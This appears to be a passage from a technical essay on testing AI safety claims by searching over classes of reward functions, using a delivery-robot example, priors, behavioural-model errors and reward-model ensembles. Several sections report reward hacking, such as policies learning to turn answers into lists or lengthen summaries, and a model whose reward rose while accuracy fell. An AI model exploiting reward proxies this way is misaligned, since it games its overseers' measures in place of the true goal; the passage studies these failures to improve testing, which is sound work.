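Another reply is to look at how a person reaches a decision. In an example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. Perhaps she wants to win money and has worked out from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and his confidence has convinced her that he will. The two rewards are exact opposites, and both explain the call. If Alice were a program, someone could read its code to see whether it calculates the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it calls when a win is likely or unlikely. But they would still need to know what the variables stand for, and nobody can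 yet read a human brain that way.

A tester can ask Alice what she wants, but her answer is one more piece of behaviour. It counts as evidence only if the tester assumes that she understands the question and is trying to answer truthfully. Most people would accept that assumption, but the report on a safety test should still state it because the verdict depends on it.

### Testing without a prior

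Some researchers would rather avoid priors. Lazzati and Metelli take the worst case over the feasible set because they have no distribution over rewards and know only that the true reward is in the set. A wrong guess about probabilities also can't make the worst case too low, as long as the set does contain the true reward.

In the household example, the result can depend heavily on such a guess. Suppose the tester is unsure about the 3 per cent probability assigned to the person in hiding, and moves probability between that resident and the one who doesn't mind the path. If the test averages over the worst 5 per cent, the robot fails whenever the person in hiding has a probability above about 0.15 per cent, or 1 in 650. If it averages over the whole posterior, the robot fails only above about 4.5 per cent. Few testers could say with confidence whether the true probability is above or below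 1 in 650.

The objection to using the worst case is that it treats a remote possibility like a likely one. Brown, Niekum and Petrik give the example of a robot that will not cross a new patch of red flooring because it might be lava. Restricting the class of reward functions still requires someone to judge which ones are credible, and it allows only two grades of credibility, inside the class or outside it.

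A tester can combine the two approaches by reporting the break-even probability, at which the verdict changes. Readers can then apply their own beliefs, as they can with a break-even distance. It is also easier to argue about "the robot fails if more than 1 household in 650 has a reason like this" than about a prior over thousands of reward functions. The tester needs no prior if even the worst case passes; otherwise, the break-even probability shows how much the verdict depends on the prior.

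### Whose uncertainty the prior expresses

Many papers treat the prior as the system's own initial belief about what people want. Marklund and colleagues object that the designer chooses this prior, so it is part of what needs evaluating. If the makers of the delivery robot gave it a firm belief that nobody minds cameras, and the tester used the same belief, the robot would pass because of that mistake. Marklund and colleagues instead take the prior to express the uncertainty of the designer or a third party.

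They also explain how designers can be uncertain about their own preferences. In their account, a designer could in principle write down exactly what they want, given enough time, but has not yet done so and doesn't know what the finished description would contain. They call this specification uncertainty. It suggests that asking someone to think harder about a case can be as informative as watching them for longer.

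An independent tester judging a policy on behalf of strangers, by contrast, can base part of the prior on a survey. If 6 households in 200 have a serious reason to keep cameras away from the bedroom, 3 per cent is a reasonable starting point. If none of the 200 do, the true share could still be as high as 1.5 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To bring that upper limit below the break-even probability of 1 in 650, the tester would need to survey about 1,960 households and find no such case.

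A survey figure of 3 per cent describes uncertainty about who lives in a single house, but if the makers sell robots to a thousand houses, it means that about thirty contain somebody whom the robot would put in danger. A good average across the other 970 houses does not make those people safer.

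## Checking whether the class of rewards is too narrow

When a safety claim passes the test, the result doesn't show whether the class of rewards is too narrow, so that is when the tester has most reason to look for omissions. The rewards may all lack a term for something people care about. The tester may have used a wrong model of how people act on what they want, or fitted a single reward to people who disagree. If the rewards were learned, they may all contain the same mistake.

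### Features that the class leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model what happens when an objective omits part of what people value. The world has L attributes, and the person's utility rises with each of them. Each attribute has a minimum value, and resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute requires less of another. A robot optimises a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest.

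They prove that if the optimisation settles on some state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value there. Otherwise the robot could improve on that state by giving up a little of a missing attribute and using the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes.

The paper's example is a content recommender whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and quality. Suppose no attribute can fall below 0 and the recommender starts at 2, 3, 6 and 6, a utility of 17. The proxy is highest when revenue and quality are both about 7.07 and the other two are 0, which brings utility down to 14.1. The best possible state has 5 of each attribute and a utility of 20.

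The loss is modest here because no attribute can fall below 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if a missing attribute can fall far enough. Their condition is that, for any level of utility, the states within the resource limit that reach that level form a closed and bounded set.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that this theorem predicts harm only when the lowest possible value is low enough. For example, if utility is happiness plus beauty, maximising happiness alone ends at a utility of about 4.25, which is worse than starting with 3 of each (a utility of 6) but better than starting with 2 of each (a utility of 4). The condition also rules out any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. Neth replaces it with a condition called Actual Balance, which requires that some attribute missing from the proxy is above its minimum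 now, and that every state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present one.

A tester can put this to residents as a question. Could any delivery be so fast, and any lawn so perfect, that it would make up for having no privacy in the bedroom at all? If they say no, a pass from a class without a term for privacy means little for a robot trained hard on speed and grass. (All these results describe optimisation carried to its end, and training may stop well before that.)

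A class of rewards can be too narrow even if its rewards include every attribute people care about. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to proxies that include all of these attributes, and finds conditions under which some of those proxies are still catastrophic. The tester therefore has to vary how the attributes combine as well as which ones are included.

### Adding a feature and rerunning the test

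Testers often assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. This makes the worst case easy to find and interpret, as in the linear version of max-min training, and estimating a few weights takes far less data than estimating a full table of rewards. But a feature missing from the list has a weight of exactly 0, however much data the testers collect, and behavior that depends on it distorts the other weights. Suppose a resident steers deliveries along a longer route to avoid the bedroom windows. If the only features are speed and damage to the grass, the best-fitting weights will imply that the resident prefers slow deliveries.

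To check whether the class is too narrow, the tester can add a feature and run the test again. Suppose the learned reward is 1 for the long way, 0.9 for the path and 0 for the lawn, and the new feature subtracts w for passing a window, which happens on the path but not on the long way. The robot on the path then has a regret of 0.1 + w, so at ε = 0.5 it fails once w exceeds 0.4. If every available policy passed the same number of windows, w would not change the regret and the tester could leave the feature out.

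The tester can use residents' choices to estimate whether w could be above 0.4. They can show a resident 40 pairs of deliveries that take equally long and do the same damage to the grass, with only one of each pair passing a window. Without the new feature, the resident should split their choices evenly under every reward in the class. If the resident picks the delivery away from the window 30 times, the class is missing something, since chance would produce 30 or more such choices only about once in 900 tries. At a noise level of β = 0.5, the 30 choices correspond to w = 0.5 × ln 3, or about 0.55. The 95 per cent interval for w runs from 0.2 to 0.9, so these answers justify adding the feature but do not show whether the robot fails.

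This works only for features that somebody thinks of. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses the fact that any true reward equals the proxy plus some correction, which may differ for every transition. The method collects comparisons between runs of the policy trained on the proxy and runs of a reference policy. It then fits a neural network to the correction, keeping the correction near zero wherever the proxy is already consistent with the comparisons. On benchmarks with simulated comparisons, this needed substantially fewer of them than learning a reward from scratch. A tester can use the fitted correction to find features nobody has named. If the large corrections all fall on one stretch of the path, the next step is to check what is beside that stretch.

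### A wrong model of the person

The accuracy of the feasible set depends on the model of behaviour used to derive it. Skalse and Abate work out how wrong that model can be before a tester with unlimited data infers a wrong reward. Suppose the tester assumes that a person with reward R behaves as f(R), while the person actually behaves as g(R). The tester will infer some reward R′ with f(R′) = g(R). The inference is sound if R′ and R always agree on what the tester needs to know, such as the best policies or the ranking of all policies.

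| Model the tester assumes | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| People act optimally | None | None |
| An action's probability is proportional to exp(best return after it/β) | Any, if people take the best actions most often and every action sometimes | A wrong noise level |
| People maximise return plus β times entropy | A wrong noise level, and others that are hard to describe | A wrong noise level |

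Limiting regret requires knowing the whole ranking, so a safety claim depends on the right-hand column. Suppose a resident values the long way at 1, the path at 0.9 and the lawn at 0. The resident steers the long way 70 times in 100 and otherwise picks one of the other two routes at random. A tester who assumes the second model with β = 0.5 identifies the best route correctly but infers a value of 1 − 0.5 × ln(70/15), or 0.23, for both the path and the lawn. The robot on the path then appears to have a regret of 0.77, although its true regret is 0.1.

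The error can also hide a failure. Another resident values the path at only 0.1 but, out of habit, takes it 40 times in 100 and the long way 45 times. The tester then estimates that the resident values the path at 0.94, and passes a robot whose true regret is 0.9.

### Errors in the discount factor

None of these models is robust to any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate measure the resulting error in the inferred reward as a STARC distance, scaled so that rewards with opposite rankings are 1 apart. However small the error in the discount factor, none of the models can guarantee a distance below 0.5, at which point two rewards are almost unrelated.

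These are worst cases over all possible rewards, and an ordinary example can be much milder. Suppose crossing the lawn saves a resident effort worth 1 and causes damage that shows ten steps later. The resident crosses half the time and so must be indifferent between crossing and not crossing. If the resident discounts at γ = 0.9, the size of the damage is 1/0.9¹⁰, or 2.87. A tester who assumes γ = 0.91 gets 2.57, which is close. A tester who assumes 0.99 gets 1.11 and concludes that a robot that always crosses has no regret. With the true damage of 2.87 and the same discount factor of 0.99, the robot's regret is 1.6.

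Skalse and Abate prove another alarming result of this kind, that small changes in observed behaviour can correspond to large changes in the reward. Their proof relies on people who are almost indifferent to everything, and they suggest excluding rewards below a minimum size. The minimum margin for near-ties in the feasible set has much the same effect.

A harder problem is that people may not have a constant discount factor. Behavioural research suggests that they discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight such as 1/(1 + t). *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a gym membership. Buying it is worth −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30. For someone still deciding, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is more than the 0 for going home.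 Once they have bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home.

If a tester assumes a constant discount factor (exponential discounting) and sees someone pay for a membership and leave, the only rewards that make this optimal give buying a membership a value of 0 or more. The tester would have to conclude that the person doesn't mind paying for nothing. The paper proves that if people discount in any non-exponential way, behaviour alone generally can't identify the correct optimal policy.

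### Swapping the behavioural model

A tester can check how much the preference model matters by refitting the rewards under a different one and rerunning the test. Knox and colleagues give an example in which the choice of model changes what a person's answer implies about the rewards. One clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. In another, a car escapes an imminent crash with a scrape. Most people would probably prefer the second clip. If their answers depend on the sum of rewards within each clip, scraping a wall must have a higher reward than driving freely. If they depend on regret, meaning how far the driving fell short of the best possible from that position, the scrape only has to be better than a crash.

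To compare the two models, Knox and colleagues had people judge clips of a delivery van on a grid. They first taught participants the reward function, in dollars, so that only the model of behaviour was in doubt. The data contain 1,812 answers from 50 people. On held-out answers, the average loss (minus the log of the probability assigned to the actual answer) was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the sum of rewards and 0.69 for tossing a coin. These losses correspond to probabilities of about 57, 54 and 50 per cent for a typical answer.

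Over 1,812 answers, a difference of 0.05 is overwhelming evidence for the regret model over the sum model. But 57 per cent is not much better than chance, and the shortfall could arise because people answered carelessly or because their answers follow a third model that nobody has tried. Asking some questions twice would help to distinguish these explanations. If people contradict themselves about as often as the model mispredicts them, a better model wouldn't predict their answers much more accurately.

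The swap matters most when data are scarce. When Knox and colleagues fitted rewards to large sets of these answers, both models led to near-optimal policies, but with small sets the regret model did so more often.

### One reward for several people

Suppose two residents share a house. One values the long way at 1, the path at 0.6 and the lawn at 0. The other values the lawn at 1, the path at 0.6 and the long way at 0. The tester pools equal numbers of their comparisons, with β = 0.5. In the pooled data, the long way and the lawn beat each other equally often, and the path beats each of them 54 times in 100. The reward that fits these figures puts the path 0.08 above the other two routes, so the robot has no regret when it takes the path. But each resident values their favourite route 0.4 above the path, so with ε at 0.3 the claim fails for both of them even though it holds for the fitted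 reward.

The fitted reward reproduces the pooled figures exactly, so the fit can't show whether the class is too narrow. Holding out comparisons at random doesn't help, because the held-out ones have the same averages. The tester has to fit a separate reward to half of each resident's answers and use it to predict that resident's other half. On the choice between the long way and the lawn, the pooled reward has a loss of 0.69, no better than random guessing, while a resident's own reward has a loss of 0.37.

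The published losses from the van experiment pool all 50 people. Knox and colleagues also removed anyone who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred running into a sheep. This was reasonable because participants knew what each event was worth. In a safety test, nobody knows the right answers in advance, and a similar filter could remove the people with unusual preferences whom the class of rewards should cover.

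The tester can build the class from one group of people and test it on a second group. For each person in the second group, the tester checks whether the class contains a reward that predicts their answers about as well as the reward fitted to that person. Even if the class passes for all 50 people in the second group, up to 6 per cent of similar people could still fall outside it, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. With 50 answers per person, each fitted reward is fairly uncertain, so a person should count as outside the class only when every reward in it predicts their answers clearly worse than their own fitted reward does.

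### Reward models that share an error

Someone testing a language model might train several reward models and use them as the reward class. Reward models are neural networks that learn from people's comparisons how to score answers. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied how varied such a collection is. At each of three model sizes, they pretrained five language models with different random seeds. For each task, they then trained each one five times on the same human judgements, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

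The 25 reward models had similar accuracy on familiar data. The largest ones agreed with people on 71.4 per cent of held-out comparisons of summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of the same 16 outputs, they disagreed more than half the time.

Summaries chosen by averaging over five reward models with different pretraining beat the original system's summaries 90 per cent of the time, as judged by a larger reward model. The figure was 87.3 per cent for five models with the same pretraining and 85.3 per cent for a single model.

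A chatbot trained on the average score of several reward models still learned to turn answers into lists. In the human data, about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists, so the data gave no reason to favour them. After training, roughly half of the chatbot's answers were lists. In the summarising task, the summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that training can push a policy far from the human data, into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. A class made up of these models could easily contain no reward that penalises the lists.

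Agreement between the models doesn't rule out an error that they all share. Afrin and Shihab (2026) explain why in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Each model's score for an answer equals the answer's true quality plus that model's error. If the quality were higher by any amount h and every model's error were lower by h, all the scores would stay the same. The scores alone therefore can't distinguish a shared error from real quality, and disagreement between models reveals only the errors that differ.

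Training more models doesn't help much either. If the errors of J models have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error of their average has variance

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

At ρ = 0.5, 25 models are worth 1.9 independent ones, and no number of models is worth more than 2.

Finding a shared error requires an outside measure of quality, but noise in that measure shifts every model's apparent error by the same amount, so it looks exactly like a shared error. Afrin and Shihab propose using two outside measures with independent noise, such as an exact checker and a separate judge. The tester computes the models' errors against each measure and takes the covariance between the two sets of errors. Because the noise is independent, it drops out, leaving only the covariance that comes from the models.

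Two other papers are consistent with this. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging reward models from different training runs reduces reward hacking, and derives how fast the benefit grows. This is compatible with the lists because averaging can remove only what differs between runs. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model trained on the combined verdicts of several other models at first became more accurate at school mathematics problems. With further training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, as also happened with a single evaluator.

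A tester should keep the models in such a collection as separate alternatives and not average them, because one credible reward under which the policy fails is enough to reject the safety claim. A result from question answering suggests that averaging can hide a correct minority answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the 90.5 per cent of the best single model, yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. Keeping the models separate does produce more false alarms, since a model that disagrees with all the others is often wrong.

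### Planting a known failure

The most direct check is to see whether the class can detect a failure everybody recognises. Michaud, Gleave and Russell did something similar with single learned rewards in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020). They trained reward models on the correct rewards from an expert's runs, which is much easier than learning from people. In one small grid world, the agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal that appeared in one of two corners, and the learned reward closely matched the true one.

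Hand-made images showed that the model had learned a different rule. It output about 1 whenever no goal was visible, which worked in training because the agent covers the goal when it reaches it. When the experimenters deleted the goal, the output was close to 1 even though the agent had not reached a goal. When they put goals in both corners, the output was close to 0 even though the agent had reached one of them. In the Atari game Seaquest, another model relied mainly on the score display, and its output became much noisier when they removed the display.

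Although the faulty grid reward gave strange outputs, policies trained on it did almost as well as those trained on the true one, even with two goals on the grid. Michaud and colleagues point out that this was luck. If the grid contained an object that deleted all the goals, an agent trained on the learned reward would go straight to it and earn no true reward.

A tester can also write down a policy that everyone agrees is unacceptable and calculate its worst regret over the class. If that regret stays within ε, no reward in the class adequately captures what is wrong with the policy. For example, the policy could be a copy of the robot on the path that turns its camera towards the bedroom as it passes. If the only features are speed and damage to the grass, the two robots have the same return under every reward in the class, so no choice of weights can fail the copy and pass the original.

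To check a collection of reward models, the tester can rewrite plain answers as lists without changing their content, then ask people to compare the two versions. If people are evenly split but every model scores the lists higher, the models share an error.

Someone who didn't build the class should plant the failures, because the builder has usually already included the concerns they thought of. If the class misses 5 of 20 failures chosen by an outsider, it very likely misses others that nobody planted.

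### Widening without failing every policy

All these checks add rewards to the class, and enough additions would bring back the unrestricted class, under which every policy fails. For example, a weighted sum with one feature for each state-action pair can represent any reward on states and actions. To keep the class restricted, each addition must have its own evidence and include only the rewards which that evidence supports.

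| Addition | Evidence that justifies it | What stays out |
|---|---|---|
| A new feature | People choose unevenly between cases that differ only in that feature | Weights larger than the answers support, or of the opposite sign |
| Rewards fitted under another model of behaviour | That model predicts held-out answers about as well | Rewards that fit under none of the models |
| A separate reward for some people | It predicts their later answers better than the pooled reward does | Tastes with no known example |
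| A reward without the shared error | People or an outside measure contradict every model on the same cases | Changes to cases that nobody has checked |

One documented case is enough to show that somebody has a particular reward, so the evidence need not come from a survey. A resident hiding from a violent former partner may never be among the people who compare videos, and a tester who insisted on such comparisons would leave out some of the worst harms. The prior accounts for how common people with that reward are.

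To check that the class has not become too wide, the tester reruns the test after each addition on a planted success, which is a policy that everyone agrees is acceptable, such as the robot that always goes the long way. If the window feature can only subtract from the reward, this robot still has no regret, while the robot on the path fails once the penalty exceeds 0.4. If the tester also lets the feature add up to 0.9, the class includes rewards that favor having the robot at the window, so the robot that goes the long way has a regret of 0.8 and both robots fail. The resident's choices already rule out those rewards, because the resident avoided the window in 30 of 40 comparisons and the resulting interval for the penalty, 0.2 to 0.9, is entirely above zero.

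## Judging a counterexample and reporting the result

When a search finds a counterexample to a safety claim, it returns a reward function and a rival policy that does better under it than the tested policy. The tester then has to work out whether the tested policy is at fault, whether anyone could hold that reward function, or whether the evidence was too limited to show that any policy is safe. The delivery robot has only three routes, so we can do the calculation by hand.

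### The delivery robot in numbers

Score each route from 0 to 1 on three features. (The path is paved, and the robot's wheels rattle on it under the bedroom windows.)

| Route | Time saved | Lawn spared | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Path | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Long way | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A reward function gives time, lawn and quiet the nonnegative weights t, l and q, which add up to 1. A route's return is its weighted score. The claim is that the robot on the path has a regret of at most 0.1 under every reward function in the class.

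The first case gives weight only to time and lawn, so l = 1 − t. The lawn route is worth t, the long way 1 − t and the path 1 − 0.4t. The path is best until t reaches 5/7 (about 0.71). Above that, the lawn route is best and the path's regret is 1.4t − 1, which rises to 0.4 at t = 1, so the claim is false.

But the resident has told the tester that they would rather spare 0.6 of the lawn than save 0.4 of the time. So 0.6l ≥ 0.4t, and t is at most 0.6. The path is the best route under every reward that remains, so its regret is 0. This would still hold if the resident had misjudged the difference between the two options by 0.11, because t would be at most 0.71.

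If the class also includes reward functions that value quiet, the answer puts no limit on q, the weight on quiet, because both options in that comparison were equally noisy. The answer still requires l ≥ 2t/3. The path falls short of the long way by q − 0.6t and of the lawn route by 0.4t + q − l. Neither shortfall can exceed q, and the first equals q when t is 0. The path's worst regret for a given q is therefore q, and the claim fails if the class allows q to exceed 0.1.

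Gaps like this are common in demonstrations too. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person teaching a robot to carry a coffee cup past a laptop. The teacher concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the distance to the laptop varies between demonstrations. The teacher may not care about the laptop, or may have been unable to attend to everything at once. In the paper's model, a feature's effect on behaviour depends on its weight multiplied by the teacher's attention to it, so when attention is close to zero, any weight is consistent with the demonstrations.

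### Running the same search against other policies

Every reward function has a best policy, which has no regret under that function. So a tester who tries other policies only against the reward function under which the path failed can always find one that passes. The proper control is to search the whole class of reward functions again for each comparison policy, using the same threshold.

The table shows each route's worst regret. The last column shows the lowest worst regret any policy can achieve, including policies that choose a route at random.

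| Weights in the class | Lawn route | Path | Long way | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time and lawn, before the answer | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Time and lawn, after the answer | 1 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Quiet at any weight, after the answer | 1 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Quiet at most 0.1, after the answer | 1 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.08 |

If quiet may take any weight, all three routes fail. The lawn route fails for somebody who cares only about the lawn, the path for somebody who cares only about quiet, and the long way for somebody who puts a weight of 0.6 on time and 0.4 on the lawn. Even the best mixture of routes still fails. Out of every 13 deliveries, it uses the lawn route for 3, the path for 3 and the long way for 7, and its worst regret is 3/13, or about 0.23. The tester could have predicted the path's failure before anybody built the robot, so the class does not discriminate at this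 threshold.

This doesn't show that the path is acceptable. If the resident puts a weight of 0.9 on quiet, the path is a bad route. The control shows only that the evidence is too weak to approve any robot, and the remedy is to find out how much the resident values quiet. The control's result also depends on ε. At ε = 0.4, the long way would pass and the other two would fail, so the path's failure would count against it.

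With quiet capped at 0.1, only the path passes. The two failures are useful because they show that the class can still detect a bad route.

Like the limit on correlation, the cap has to come from evidence, not from the values at which the path passes. If the cap is between 0.1 and about 0.138, the path fails but some mixtures pass, such as taking the long way on 5 deliveries in 18 and the path on the rest. Above about 0.138, every policy fails.

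For larger problems, Regan and Boutilier give a way to calculate the last column. One program finds the policy with the smallest worst regret against a short list of rewards, each paired with its best rival policy. A second program finds the reward that gives this policy the most regret and adds it to the list. The two steps repeat until the second program finds no reward that gives the policy more regret than those already listed. The first program's figure is always a lower limit on the worst regret of any policy. If it exceeds ε, every policy must fail and the tester can stop.

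### Checking the counterexample itself

Some failures come from the units of reward, so the tester should put the counterexample in canonical form and check whether it still fails. For example, the path has a regret of 0.2 under weights of 0, 0.8 and 0.2, but only 0.06 under weights of 5/18, 9/18 and 4/18, even though both sets of weights rank every policy in the same order. Both sets add up to 1, but that does not put the two rewards on a common scale. Proportional regret does, and it is 0.25 under both. The path's proportional regret exceeds a limit of 0.1 once quiet's weight exceeds 1/11, or 0.091, so the failure does not come from the units.

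A counterexample also has to fit the evidence, and it should fit by more than a tie. The reward that cares only about quiet is consistent with the resident's answer about lawn and time only because both options are worth 0 under it. Requiring a strict preference rules out this reward but barely lowers the path's possible regret, because weights of 0.01 on the lawn and 0.99 on quiet still fit the answer and give a regret of 0.99.

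The next step is the comparison-policy control, which checks whether any other policy survives every reward function in the class. If one does, the counterexample is informative about the path. If none does, the tester should treat the counterexample as a question for the resident, not yet as a finding.

Finally, the tester should check whether people would recognise the preference as one that somebody could hold. An optimiser tends to return the most damaging reward, which is often absurd. Few residents would let a robot ruin the lawn and take all day for the sake of silence. But the claim already fails at weights of 0, 0.89 and 0.11, which describe somebody who is never in a hurry, loves the garden and would also like some quiet, as a retired gardener might. The tester should therefore look for the most ordinary reward that breaks the claim and show people that one.

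### Asking the person about the disputed outcomes

A counterexample includes two outcomes, one from the tested policy and one from the rival. The most direct way to settle which is better is to show the person both and ask. Preference-learning methods often choose their questions in much the same way. *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (2020), for example, has the person compare the current recommendation with its best challenger.

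This takes far fewer answers than learning the whole reward. Regan and Boutilier simulated 20 random problems, each with 50 unknown rewards, and asked only whether a particular reward was above some number. They asked about rewards that were still uncertain and that mattered to the current policy or the competing policy. After fewer than 100 questions on average, they had a policy with provably no regret, although 68 per cent of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained.

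For the robot, the worst-case reward function in the uncapped class favours quiet, so the tester asks the resident to compare the path with the long way. If the resident prefers the path, q is at most 0.6t and the path's worst regret drops from 1 to 0.15. The new worst-case reward function has weights of about 0.44, 0.29 and 0.26 and favours the lawn route, so the tester next asks the resident to compare the path with the lawn route. If the resident prefers the path again, it is the best of the three routes and has no regret.

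If the resident prefers the long way, the tester still doesn't know by how much. The tester can check whether the margin is more than 0.1 by adding 0.1 to the path's score on every feature. Because the weights add up to 1, this is worth exactly 0.1 to any resident. The path already spares the whole lawn, so its lawn score can't go any higher, and the tester subtracts 0.1 from the long way's lawn score instead. The resident then compares a delivery that scores 0.7, 1 and 0.1 with one that scores 0, 0.9 and 1. If they still pick the second, their regret is above 0.1 and the claim is false for them.

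A question can also target a weight directly. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, make up pairs of outcomes for people to choose between, and suggest rounding the numbers to make them easier to judge. Here, we could ask whether the resident would rather have a silent delivery or spare an extra tenth of the lawn. If they choose the lawn, q is at most a tenth of l and so at most 1/11, and the path passes whether the limit of 0.1 applies to plain regret or to proportional regret.

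However, that answer has to be very precise, because an error of just over 0.01 in the resident's judgement could push q above 0.1. A direct comparison of the path with a rival tolerates much larger errors. If the resident picks the path and misjudges the difference by up to 0.1, the path's regret against that rival is still no more than 0.1.

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, asked 26 people to compare the results of different ways of allocating donor hearts. Each result had six features, such as life years gained and survival on the waiting list, and the weights on them were non-negative and added up to 1, as they do here. Each person answered about 40 questions to fit the weights, then ten more. The fitted weights matched 76 per cent of these ten answers exactly, 78 per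 cent with a tolerance of 0.01 and 91 per cent with a tolerance of 0.1. Some of the misses must come from the fitted weights and not from the people, but a verdict that needs answers accurate to 0.01 looks unsafe.

It therefore makes sense to ask more than once, in different words. If each answer has an 80 per cent chance of being right and the errors are independent, the majority of five answers is right 94 per cent of the time. Disputed pairs may also be easier to judge than most. In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) choose pairs of robot paths in which either path would be a serious mistake if the user wanted the other. In a driving task, simulated users answered these correctly with an average probability of 0.94, compared with 0.84 for pairs chosen to be informative about the weights.

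Zilberstein and colleagues argue that people should be asked about results, such as deaths and miles travelled, rather than which patient should get a heart, because the second kind of question mixes up what people want with how to get it. Their screen listed both options in ordinary units, showed the differences, and had a button for "too close to call". For the robot, the units would be minutes, square metres of grass and seconds of rattling.

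A list like that is weak for safety testing because it shows only the features already in the class. A resident who minds the camera would see nothing to object to. Showing a video of the delivery or asking for reasons could reveal the objection.

Merker and colleagues have the robot name the feature it is unsure about, for example "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and then request new demonstrations. This recovered the reward better than untargeted requests did, both in simulation and when people taught a real arm. Naming a feature might also lead people to give it too much weight, since someone who has just heard a question about noise will be thinking about it. The tester could ask some people about the same pair without mentioning noise and see whether the answers change.

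### Showing behaviour that has never happened

The disputed outcome may be one that nobody has recorded, or that would be dangerous to stage. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, deal with this by generating it. Their method, ReQueST, first learns a model of how the environment works. It then uses the model to make up four kinds of behaviour for the user to label as good, neutral or unsafe:

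- behaviour on which several learned rewards disagree,
- behaviour that the learned reward scores very highly, which exposes cases where it is wrong,
- behaviour that it scores very badly,
- behaviour unlike anything the user has labelled so far.

The first kind resembles a disputed pair, since it focuses on cases where credible rewards differ. The second suggests a check on a counterexample. If the tester shows a resident the best delivery under the alternative reward and the resident finds it ridiculous, that reward is probably not the resident's.

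In one experiment, researchers trained a simulated agent to reach a goal from a corner far from a trap, then moved it to a corner beside the trap. Methods that used questions only about behaviour in the training set-up collected no information about the trap, and their agents got caught 75 per cent of the time. ReQueST used questions about imagined visits to the trap, and its agent never entered it.

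Invented behaviour can be too strange to judge. Reddy and colleagues' method has a setting that trades realism against information. In the trap experiment, the useful questions showed behaviour that was impossible from the starting corner, while in a car-racing game the realistic questions worked best. All their users were simulated, so these results don't measure how well people can judge strange clips.

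Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tested the method with real people in a 3D world with cliffs. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring so that the system could learn to generate video, but only 10 hours judging the generated clips. Training an agent this way involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary trial and error, and nearly all the falls were contractors' mistakes while exploring. A tester who already has a simulator can skip the exploration.

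The method relies on a person being able to see when a clip shows something unsafe or is leading up to it. That works for cliffs, but it would not work for the resident hiding from a violent former partner, because a clip of the robot rolling past the window looks harmless and the danger arises only if the footage later leaks. For harms like that, the tester has to describe the consequences as well as show the behaviour.

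### Writing the report

A reader who disagrees with the tester's judgement should still be able to use the result. Before anybody has asked the resident about quiet, the report on the robot could look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The path's regret is at most 0.1, with weights that add up to 1 |
| Reward class | Non-negative weights on time, lawn and quiet that fit one answer about lawn and time |
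| Break-even value | A weight of 0.1 on quiet |
| Mildest counterexample | Just past break-even: time 0, lawn 0.89, quiet 0.11 |
| Controls, quiet at any weight | All three routes fail, and no policy can guarantee less than 0.23 |
| Controls, quiet at most 0.1 | The path passes; the lawn route (1) and the long way (0.36) fail |
| Search effort | Exact, covering every corner of the class |
| Open question | Does the resident prefer the path or the long way? |
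| Verdict | Passes if quiet weighs at most 0.1, otherwise undecided |

"Undecided" should be a separate result from pass and fail. Calling this result a failure would treat missing evidence as a flaw in the path, and calling it a pass would assume that the resident doesn't mind the noise.

The break-even value serves the same purpose as the break-even distance in the driving tests, but its unit is one that residents can argue about. If the controls include many comparison policies whose correct verdicts are known, a tester can also use them to estimate error rates. Brown and colleagues define a test partly by how often it passes a policy that breaks the limit and how often it fails one that meets the limit. A tester can estimate the first rate from planted failures.

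Search effort matters most when the search finds nothing. Suppose the class allows a weight of up to 0.11 on quiet. The path fails under only about 1 in 750 of the weightings in the class, so a tester who tried 500 of them at random would miss the failure about half the time. Regret is always worst at a corner of this class, so checking its four corners finds the failure. The tester therefore has to report whether the search only found no counterexample in 500 tries or showed that none exists in the class.

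Elimelech and colleagues judge search methods by the total length of simulation they need to find a failure, and note that finding one is often very hard when the controller is well trained. When the search is over rewards, most of the effort goes into finding a good rival under each reward. A report should therefore include how many rewards the tester tried, how they chose them, and how they searched for rivals.

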